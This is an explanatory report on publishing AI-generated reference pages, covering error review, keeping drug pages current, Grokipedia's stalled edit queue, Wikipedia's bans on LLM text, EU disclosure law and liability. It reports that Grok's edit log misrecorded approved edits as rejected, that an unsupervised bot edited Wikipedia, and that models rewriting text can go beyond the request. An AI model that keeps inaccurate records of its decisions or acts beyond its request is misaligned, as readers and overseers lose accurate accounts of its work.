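A publisher can discourage reflexive approval by requiring reviewers to record the passage that supports each dangerous claim, as Wiki Education's contributors do. It can also plant known errors in the review queue, count how many each reviewer finds, and remove any that remain before publication. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones. A sample in which they find no errors would then need about 40,000 claims instead of 30,000 to show an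 error rate below 1 in 10,000.

Wiki Education concluded that its staff would need far longer to verify generated articles than to research and write their own. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar problem with generated replies, based on a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. Generating pages may therefore save little or no labour unless someone has already checked the records that supply most of the risky values.

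### Why average accuracy is a poor release criterion

Suppose one system makes 1,000 errors in a million claims, all of them wrong doses. Another makes 10,000 errors, all of them wrong founding dates for drug companies. The first is 99.9% accurate and the second 99%, but the second is much safer to publish.

Tests of real systems also show that generated text can be rated well overall and still contain potentially harmful errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, in which generated and physician-written versions received equivalent ratings for overall quality, but the generated ones had more errors, mostly omissions, and reviewers judged them potentially more harmful. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors mostly liked the generated summaries of patients' records, but one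 summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". That error could have led to the wrong treatment, but it would barely change an average score.

Errors can also be fairly common without being dangerous. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. A publisher that looked only at the 18% error rate might reject text that just needed routine correction.

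A publisher should therefore set a separate requirement for each level of harm. For example, it could hold back any page with an unsupported dose, contraindication or interaction, however accurate the rest is. For fees and enrolment figures, it could compare every value with the official record and have an editor check a sample of the surrounding sentences. For historical background, it could accept a small measured error rate and correct mistakes as readers report them.

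## Keeping published pages current and correcting them

A page can pass every check before release and still be wrong a month later because the facts have changed. Readers can't tell this from the text, so the publisher has to monitor the sources for as long as the page is online.

### How a correct page becomes wrong

| Change | Example | Resulting fault |
|---|---|---|
| New label | A regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose | The page gives a dose above the limit |
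| Safety warning | A regulator reports a newly discovered reaction | The page omits it |
| Withdrawal | A company takes a drug off the market | The page still presents it as a treatment |
| Revised statistic | A statistics office changes last year's growth figure in a new data release | The page gives the old figure |
| Merger | Bloomsburg, Lock Haven and Mansfield universities became Commonwealth University of Pennsylvania in 2022 | The page describes a university that no longer exists on its own |

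Such changes are common for drugs. The trade journal AJMC reports on a study of 560 new medicines approved in the United States between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024, 23.2% had been withdrawn, given a new or stronger boxed warning, or named in an official safety communication. Only 1.4% were withdrawn, while 14.5% received a new or stronger boxed warning. The median follow-up was about 12 years, so a publisher with 1,000 similar drug pages could expect roughly 19 medicines a year to have their first such event.

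Smaller label changes are much more frequent. MedShadow, a news site about the side effects of medicines, counted 92 updates to the FDA's database of safety-related label changes in March 2025.

### Three dates that readers confuse

"Last updated" can refer to the date of the source, the date software generated the page, or the date an editor last compared the two. For a page about methotrexate generated from the drug's label, these could be May 2026, 10 June 2026 and 20 November 2026.

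| Date | In this example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source date | May 2026 | Shows which version of the label the page follows |
| Generation date | 10 June 2026 | Helps the publisher find every page from a faulty model or prompt |
| Date of last check | 20 November 2026 | Shows when someone last confirmed that the label was current and the page matched it |

Readers mainly need the source date and the date of the last check. The generation date is a poor guide to whether a page is current, because software can write a page today from a drug label that is three years out of date. An old source date is harmless if the label hasn't changed since, but only a recent check can confirm that.

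Including a date also keeps some statements accurate for longer. "In autumn 2025, 19,000 people were studying at the university" remains true after the next count, but "the university has 19,000 students" may not. Dating a dose helps much less, because a patient may follow the instruction without noticing how old it is.

### Grokipedia's five-month halt

One automated system, Grok, maintains all of Grokipedia. In the first months after launch, Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggested edit. But in summer 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting more than six weeks.

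*Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?* (Gil, 2026) describes an uncontroversial update suggested to Grokipedia to test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. The update was that SpaceX had floated on the stock market in June. Other users had already suggested it, some the day after the flotation, and were still waiting. In August, the entry still described the flotation as an upcoming event.

To find out how widespread the problem was, DiResta and Robertson typed the 10,000 most common words from Grokipedia's page titles into its search box and collected the pages it suggested. Of the more than 300,000 pages they collected, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. The researchers found no decision dated within the previous three months. On the ChatGPT entry, Grok had approved 12 suggested edits on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had decided on none since.

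In total, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted an average of 216 a week since April, or only about 3,000 by August. Either most of the 13,002 were already waiting when the halt began, or the two figures cover different sets of pages.

Spam doesn't explain why Grok stopped deciding on suggestions. Factual updates made up 97% of submissions, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of them before April. The automated accounts behind 57.8% of all suggestions stopped submitting in stages between March and mid-April, before Grok stopped making decisions. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI had abandoned the site or was preparing a major revision.

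Grok might still have been changing entries without using the public queue. To check, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the main text was the same in every pair. If those pages were a random sample, the share of changed pages would be below about 0.6% by the rule of three. Popular pages are more likely to be archived, but an active system would probably have updated those first.

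### An edit log that changed its own history

DiResta and Robertson also found that Grokipedia's log of past edit decisions was unreliable. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, had saved the site's edit records up to January 2026. When the two researchers compared these with the live site, many edits that Grok had accepted now appeared as rejected.

A mass rewrite of Grokipedia on 14 March probably caused some approved edits to appear as rejected. Each suggestion was attached to a highlighted piece of text. When the rewrite replaced that text, the software could no longer find it and marked the suggestion as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content.

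The relabelling affects readers as well as contributors, because anyone who checks the log to see whether someone has already considered an error will get the wrong answer. If the researchers calculated their 76.5% acceptance rate from the live log, the relabelling probably made it too low.

### What has happened since the restart

Grokipedia began processing edits again in late September. Монахова reported on 30 September, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, that Grok had already rechecked the entries on Barack Obama and Elon Musk. Version 0.3 followed within a day. According to Sina's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), it has a new logo and redesigned versions of the homepage and the page of live edits, which had stopped working by early March.

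Mantzarlis's check of country entries showed that the restart did not bring the content up to date, and in November Adair described Grokipedia's articles as often out of date. Resuming the processing of suggestions fixes only the pages that someone complains about or that Grok rechecks. Updating the rest would require a list of everything that had changed in the world during those five months, which a system that relies on suggestions does not have.

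### How quickly people updated Wikipedia

Human editors also leave important pages out of date. *Drug Safety in the Digital Age* (Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, 2014) examined Wikipedia's articles on prescription drugs that received new FDA safety warnings in 2011 and 2012. There were 22 warnings (Price, 2014, *Study Shows Wikipedia Rx Drug Pages Often Outdated, Inaccurate*).

| When the article included the warning | Share of articles |
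|---|---|
| Within two weeks | 41% |
| After more than two weeks | 23% |
| Not within a year | 36% |

These percentages fit 9, 5 and 8 articles out of 22, so the sample was probably very small. If 8 of 22 articles went a year without an update, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. The study is also more than a decade old, and Wikipedia's editors may be faster or slower today.

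Gaffney (2014), in *Researchers Say FDA Should Take More Active Role*, reports that views of the Wikipedia articles rose by 175% on the day of a warning. Because of the delay in updating, many people look up a drug when its page is most likely to be missing something important. Editors were quicker to update articles on drugs that affect more people, which leaves patients on less common drugs with more outdated pages.

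An automated system could do much better than this, since a program can read every warning on the day it appears. But when Grokipedia's system stopped, it seems to have stopped for all six million entries at once, whereas if one volunteer neglects a Wikipedia article, others keep working on the rest.

### Why a correction does not reach the copies

Errors can also spread beyond the page where they started. Nobody has measured how many of the roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers repeated an error, but the SpaceX entry shows how one could.

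Suppose a chatbot used the entry in August to generate a statement that SpaceX had not yet gone public, and a user put this in a company profile without naming a source. In the autumn, Grokipedia corrected the top of its entry. By then there could be several copies of the old statement, and the correction would not automatically change any of them.

| Copy | Why it stays wrong | What the first publisher can do |
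|---|---|---|
| Stored text in a search index | The search company has not fetched the page again | Keep the same address and ask for a new visit |
| The chatbot's answer | It is already in the user's conversation | Leave a visible correction for anyone who follows the link |
| The company profile | Its author may not know where the claim came from | Tell known reusers about the correction |
| A model trained on the old text | Editing a page does not change a trained model | Very little until the developer trains it again |

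xAI also adapted many of Grokipedia's entries from Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia editor corrected an error in one of the original articles in May 2026, the Grokipedia version kept the error until at least the autumn.

Copies can also mislead fact-checkers. An editor who finds the same wrong date on Grokipedia, in a chatbot's answer and in a company profile may think three sources independently confirm it, when all three repeat one mistake. The editor should trace the claim to a company filing, a drug label or another original document.

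### Retracted papers that models treat as sound

Even a formal public correction may not affect what a model writes. A journal can retract a scientific paper found to be seriously flawed and publish a notice. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT took such notices into account.

Researchers chose 217 well-known papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected, replaced or under some other doubt. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale where 4 means world-leading, 73% of the papers averaged at least 3.

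The model's age was not the main reason, since only eight of the papers had attracted their first serious criticism after its knowledge cutoff. However, the request didn't ask about retractions, and the model could not search the web. In a second test, the team took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim concerned an early species of cheetah, known from a single fossil that turned out to be forged. The journal had retracted the paper making the claim in 2012.

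For two papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract. Those papers scored 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale, so the model apparently could respond to a retraction when given the notice. A publisher can have software look up every cited paper in the Retraction Watch database, which records retractions, and give the result to the model along with the text.

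Newer tools with web access did better, but not well enough to replace that lookup. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Each tool had to give two overviews of the topic, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five parts correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for research did not do this for any paper.

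The marking was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. But in the topic overviews, the part closest to writing a reference page, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Today's models would probably score higher, but looking up a paper by its identifier is still cheaper and more reliable than asking any model.

### A maintenance procedure

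A publisher can avoid most of these failures by planning for maintenance before it releases the first page.

1. Subscribe to every source that can change a page, including drug labels, safety warnings, data releases and lists of retracted papers.
2. Store the exact version and section of the source with each claim.
3. When a source changes, find the affected pages. If the change is dangerous, put a warning on them before rewriting anything.
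4. Regenerate only the affected claims, and check them as if they were new.
5. Give each claim an expiry date, after which it needs a new check even if no alert has arrived.
6. Withdraw any page with a dangerous claim that nobody can check in time.
7. Record each change in a public log, and never alter earlier entries.

The experience of NetWellness, a health website run by three universities in Ohio, supports putting the warning first. When the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in September 2004, the staff heard about it from the news, searched for every page that mentioned it and asked the authors to revise them. This took about three weeks, most of which the staff spent waiting for authors.

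*Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals* (Embi, Acharya and colleagues, 2006) describes the site's new method. Staff subscribed to the FDA's email alerts. When an alert arrived, software turned every mention of the drug into a link to a warning page and added a box at the foot of each article. When a similar painkiller, valdecoxib (Bextra), was withdrawn in April 2005, one person did the work in less than an hour, and the warnings were online within 18 hours of the FDA's announcement. The team proposed 24 hours as a standard for all health websites.

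In its figures, 83% of the 188 visits to the affected pages in the first month led to the warning page, but only 21% of the 4,097 visits over the next 11 months did. Some of the later visitors may already have known about the withdrawal, but it would still be safer to put the warning itself at the top of the article, where readers don't need to follow a link. The late visits are also a reason not to simply delete a page about a withdrawn drug, since people keep looking for it.

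Subscriptions can fail without anyone noticing. The FDA database that had 92 updates in March 2025 had none in April as of the 24th, according to MedShadow, which contacted the agency and received only an automated reply. Software that takes an empty feed to mean nothing has changed would have reported that every page was current. It should alert an editor when a feed that usually has frequent updates stops having them, and compare the labels themselves at regular intervals.

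Regenerating only the affected claims avoids introducing errors into the correct ones. If a model gets each claim right 99.5% of the time, rewriting a page of 20 claims to change one has about a 9% chance of introducing an error among the other 19. Each claim also needs a permanent identifier so that its log entries stay attached to it when the wording changes. Grokipedia's log went wrong because it relied on the wording.

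Expiry dates should depend on how quickly a fact changes and how much harm an old version could do.

| Claim | Possible expiry | If nobody has checked it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, contraindication or interaction | 7 days after the last automatic comparison with the label | Hide the claim and link to the official label |
| Head of a government or university | 30 days | Add the date of the last check |
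| Enrolment | One month after the next data release is due | Keep the figure with its period, and note that a newer one may exist |
| Founding date | Two years | Put it in an editor's queue |

A publisher that withdraws a page should keep its address working. It can post a short notice there to explain that it could not confirm the content and to direct readers to an official source. People who arrive from an old chatbot answer would also see the notice. If xAI had put a notice on every entry in April that updates had stopped, the outdated entries would have been much less misleading.

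### One label change from alert to log

On 28 November 2023 the FDA warned of a rare but serious reaction to two epilepsy drugs, levetiracetam and clobazam. The reaction, known as DRESS, can start with a fever and rash and then damage internal organs. Suppose a publisher already had a page on levetiracetam.

An editor reads the emailed alert before any software acts on it. Some announcements in the FDA's *Drug Safety Communications* concern risks that have not been established. One from January 2024 gives an update on the agency's continuing evaluation of reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking certain diabetes and obesity drugs. A model could easily turn that into a claim that the drugs cause such thoughts. The epilepsy warning, by contrast, states that the reaction occurs, so the editor marks it as urgent.

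Software then looks for affected pages by active ingredient. The FDA's announcement lists four brand names for levetiracetam (Keppra, Keppra XR, Elepsia XR and Spritam) and two for clobazam (Onfi and Sympazan). A search for "levetiracetam" alone could miss a page that uses only the name Spritam, as well as every page about clobazam.

Within 24 hours of an FDA warning, the publisher adds a box at the top of each affected page with the date of the warning and the FDA's advice to patients, copied word for word. A model should not write this advice, because it might write that patients should stop taking an epilepsy drug at the first sign of a rash without mentioning that stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

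The permanent text has to wait for the revised label, which may appear later and on different dates for different manufacturers. Software then compares the revised label with the old one section by section. It compares whole sections because the page had no claim about DRESS, so checking only the passages behind existing claims would not be enough. The software finds new text in section 5, which contains warnings. A model drafts one new claim from that text, and a pharmacist checks it.

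| Part of the page | Before the warning | Within 24 hours | After the revised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about DRESS | None | The FDA's wording, in a box | A new claim, checked by a pharmacist |
| Source of that text | None | Safety communication of 28 November 2023 | Section 5 of the revised label, with its date |
| Dose and indication | From the old label | Unchanged | Same wording, if sections 1 and 2 match the new label |

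The dose and indication keep their original generation date but get a new source date and a new date of last check. The pharmacist also adds DRESS to the checklist of required content for this drug.

The first log entry might read "28 November 2023: added FDA warning about DRESS, a rare but serious reaction. Earlier versions of this page did not mention it." When the label text replaces the box, the publisher adds a second entry and leaves the first unchanged. It then sends both entries to any pharmacy, app or website it knows has copied the page.

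## Deciding who is responsible for a published page

A public log records what changed on a page, but not necessarily who decided the change was right. Readers who find a wrong dose need to know whom to tell, and a patient harmed by it may want to know who is liable.

### Three ways to approve a page

| Arrangement | What a reader can see | How a reader can contest an error |
|---|---|---|
| A named editor approves each page | The editor's name and qualifications, and the date of approval | Write to the editor or publisher, who usually decides in private |
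| A community reviews pages openly | Every earlier version, each change and the discussion about it | Change the page or start a discussion, which other people can join |
| A model writes and approves its own changes | The model's decisions and reasons, if the company publishes them | Send a suggestion to the same model |

A named editor is the easiest to hold responsible, but a name doesn't prove that anyone read the page carefully. If each critical fact takes two minutes to check, a page with 20 of them takes 40 minutes, and a full-time editor can check about 12 pages a day. An editor whose name appears on hundreds of new pages a day is probably approving them without checking them carefully.

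Wikipedia's open review lets anyone see and dispute a decision. However, many editors use pseudonyms, and nobody has the job of keeping a particular article correct. This may be one reason some drug articles still lacked a new safety warning after a year.

On Grokipedia, Grok itself decides whether to accept a reader's complaint that it has misread a source. The public record of its decisions is also only as reliable as the company's software, as the relabelled edit log showed. A publisher can combine the better features of these arrangements by having a named pharmacist approve every dose and letting readers comment publicly on the whole page.

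### English Wikipedia's rule

English Wikipedia has largely ruled out generated articles. Under its first guideline on the subject, from November 2025, editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They could still add generated paragraphs to existing articles.

A stricter version replaced it on 20 March 2026, after a vote that Futurism reports as 40 to 2. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions:

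- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and, after reviewing the suggestions, use some of them. The model must not add content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, they must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and must check the original article's sources.

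The first exception comes with a warning that models can go beyond the request and change a sentence so its source no longer supports it. Futurism quotes this exception as covering "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements", so editors seem to have changed the wording around the time of the vote. "Basic copyedits" is narrower and would make it harder to pass off a rewritten paragraph as polishing.

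The guideline's main reason is that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies. Most of the generated articles that Wiki Education found in its review contained cited sentences that their sources did not support. The other reason is workload. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal understanding that editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Generated articles break this understanding because a model can write in seconds what takes a volunteer hours to check.

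Agents that edit without supervision make the imbalance worse. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using a model.

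Editors had rejected earlier proposals as too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). Some still object to the new rule. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair he liked the spirit of it but didn't think it was strict enough.

Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. The guideline therefore requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone punishes an editor, and recommends checking whether the text complies with the content policies. In September 2026, English Wikipedia began warning editors when they paste text that contains hidden data from a chatbot. The warning won't appear if someone retypes the text or removes the data first.

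The rule applies to language models, not to automation in general. Wikipedia has allowed approved bots under human supervision since 2002, and one of the first turned US census data into short articles about towns. The rule therefore covers asking a model to write about a town, but not using a bot to fill in the town's population from a database.

### German Wikipedia and the cost of a ban

German Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when its contributors voted 208 to 108 to ban text generated or edited by a language model, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). The ban also covers discussion pages, and repeat offenders face a permanent block. Editors may still use AI to research a subject, find errors and correct spelling and grammar, and may publish machine translations that they have fully checked. They may not adopt a model's suggestions for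 phrasing, which English Wikipedia allows.

During the vote, heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* reported that supporters wanted "By humans, for humans" to serve as a mark of quality. Opponents argued that nobody can reliably prove a violation and that an article's quality matters more than how it was written. They also thought such a far-reaching change should need a two-thirds majority. The result was 65.8% in favour, three votes short of that threshold.

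A ban also means losing some useful articles. This matters most in languages with few volunteers, where the alternative to a generated article may be none at all. Wikimedia Deutschland describes WikiVault, a popular tool on Korean Wikipedia that helps people translate and draft articles. Its inventor sees it as an aid for beginners, not a replacement for editors. A contributor to Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, calls AI assistance a "game changer", although checking the facts takes a long time.

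Greenlandic Wikipedia did not have enough people to do that checking. Incorrect AI-supported translations increasingly filled the site, and its administrator, who was not a native speaker, asked the wider community to consider the site's future. It has since closed. The Korean and Kannada examples are based on opinions and popularity rather than measured accuracy, so they don't show that the extra articles are reliable. But they suggest that a small community can use generated drafts if it limits them to the number its members can check.

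The LLMpedia experiment gives a rough idea of what a ban excludes. Many of its articles covered subjects missing from Wikipedia, and some of those articles might give an editor a useful start. But so many of their claims lacked support that few would be fit to publish unchecked.

### What EU law requires publishers to disclose

Wikipedia's rules bind only its own contributors, but the European Union's AI Act applies to publishers generally. Under Article 50(4), whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that use. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

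The publisher's duty to inform readers has applied since 2 August 2026. A law amending the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, postponed a different duty. It gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output. These hidden marks don't fulfil the publisher's duty, because readers must be able to see the disclosure without special tools.

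The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret public interest to include public health, consumer safety and public services. They give a lifestyle website's AI-manipulated comparison of how diets affect a disease as an example that needs a label. A drug page would very probably count too. A university profile is less certain, though a page about a public university's finances or a hospital's performance could easily qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

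The exception requires more than a quick look. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, and fact-checking is the minimum.

| How the publisher handles a generated drug page | Does the exception probably apply? |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist checks the facts and the publisher accepts editorial responsibility | Yes |
| A second model checks the facts and an editor corrects the grammar | No, because automated and superficial checks don't count |
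| An editor checks a sample of pages and publishes the rest unread | Not for the unread pages |
| A pharmacist approves the page, then a model rewrites a warning | No, unless someone reviews the new text |

The last row means that a publisher that regenerates claims after a drug label changes needs either a new human review each time or a disclosure. An encyclopedia that a model writes and approves on its own can't use the exception.

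The disclosure has to be clearly visible when a reader first sees the text, for example at the start of the page. Putting it in the terms of use is not enough, because people often don't read them. Yet the guidelines allow a publisher relying on the exception to put the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility in those terms. A publisher that wants to hear about errors should put these details on the page itself.

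The law also applies to publishers outside the EU if they intend or foresee that people in the EU will use the text. Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but text published after that date does, even if it was generated earlier. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for a small or medium-sized business. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

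Because reviewed text needs no label, a reader can't conclude that a person wrote an unlabelled page. The exception requires a suitable review, but the review doesn't have to find every error. In the experiment with generated replies to patients, doctors who reviewed the drafts still sent many with mistakes.

### Whom drug-labelling law binds

The strictest rules on drug information mostly apply to the companies that sell the drugs. In the United States, the manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Labelling includes written material that accompanies a drug, even if the company sends it separately. A summary of the label on an independent website normally falls outside this definition.

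Under the US rules on prescription drug advertising, a reference work for health professionals counts as labelling if the manufacturer supplied the drug information in it and the work is distributed by the manufacturer or on its behalf. A publisher that lets a drug company provide and pay for a page may therefore not be legally independent of that company.

In the EU, the company authorised to sell a medicine is responsible for its official summary and leaflet, but the rules on advertising medicines can also apply to other people. In the *Damgaard* case (2009), which concerned a Danish journalist who had written about a rosehip product, the Court of Justice held that information from an independent third party can count as advertising if its purpose is to promote a medicine. A neutral page that sets out benefits and risks is much less likely to count as advertising than one that recommends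 a product and links to a shop.

Regulators' guidance on AI is mostly aimed at drug companies and software makers. In its 2024 reflection paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency expects companies that use a model to draft or translate official product information to supervise the model closely and check the text for factual errors before submitting it. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance deals with AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions, not with public reference pages. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency generally distinguishes software that only presents information from software that calculates something for a particular patient, which may be a medical device. Adding a dose calculator to a drug page could therefore make the publisher subject to medical device rules.

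An independent publisher could reasonably adopt the European Medicines Agency's standard voluntarily, because a wrong dose is as dangerous to the publisher's readers as to people who read a manufacturer's leaflet.

### Liability for a wrong reference book

In the best-known US case on errors in a reference book, two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988 to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

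In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher on two main grounds. It held that product liability, which can make a seller pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. The judges worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The court also held that the publisher had not been negligent, because publishers have no general duty to investigate the accuracy of what they publish.

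The court distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. Someone harmed by a generated dosing table might argue that the table is more like a chart, because people use it directly rather than read it for its ideas. That argument seems weaker for a page of ordinary prose.

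The second ground fits generated text less well. Putnam was distributing other people's work, but a publisher that generates a page has no outside author and chooses the model, instructions, sources and checks itself. A court could therefore treat the publisher more like an author, whose liability *Winter* didn't decide, and ask whether it took reasonable care. That would be hard to show if the publisher had released thousands of dose instructions that nobody had compared with the label. This is a prediction, not settled law, and *Winter* applied California law, so courts elsewhere needn't follow it.

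European product liability law makes a similar distinction. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. This is the same kind of mistake as writing "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, but it did not rule out negligence claims under national law. The EU's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but its introductory text says that information is not one.

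### Cases about generated summaries

Courts have so far dealt with generated falsehoods mainly as defamation, where the harm is to someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned about errors and the journalist had not believed the statement. The court also found no proof of negligence or of damage to Walters.

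A reference page's publisher would probably be in a weaker position on some of these points. Readers expect the page to be factual, and many may read and believe a false statement before anyone objects. The publisher also could have checked the statement before publishing it.

Published summaries have led to similar disputes. In 2025 the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In Germany, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025 over a false statement Grok had posted about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared on the company's account. The same month, a Frankfurt court refused to act against a Google overview about a surgical operation. It accepted that a false medical overview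 could be unlawful under competition law, but did not find this one false when read as a whole.

None of these cases decided whether a publisher must compensate a patient who took a dose given in generated text. The Hamburg decision suggests that a publisher can't count on avoiding responsibility by blaming its software, but it was an interim order and so is a weak precedent.

### Whether labels and disclaimers help readers

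A disclaimer may protect a publisher more than its readers. OpenAI's warnings helped its defence in *Walters*, but a patient who reads that "AI can make mistakes" still cannot tell which dose is wrong.

Experiments suggest that labels can change how much people trust a text. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor using AI. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved, and were less willing to follow the advice. An AI label on a drug page could therefore make readers ignore a correct warning.

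In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling news headlines "AI-generated" made people consider them less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-generated arguments about public policy. Almost 95% of those who saw a label about who wrote the argument believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how far the argument changed their views or how accurate they thought the argument was.

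The results may differ because of the subject, since people probably care more about who wrote medical advice than who wrote a policy argument. All three experiments put the label where participants were likely to see it, so they provide little evidence about whether people notice a line at the foot of a web page. The experiments measured opinions and intentions, not whether patients took a medicine correctly.

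A more useful notice would describe how the page was checked as well as the AI's role. For example, the methotrexate page could begin, "A language model drafted this page. On 20 November 2026, a pharmacist compared every dose with the US label of May 2026." The pharmacist's name, a link to the label and a way to report an error would follow. The experiments didn't test a notice like this, so a publisher should try it on readers. It could give them a page with a deliberate dosing error and see whether the notice makes them more likely to open the label and find the error.
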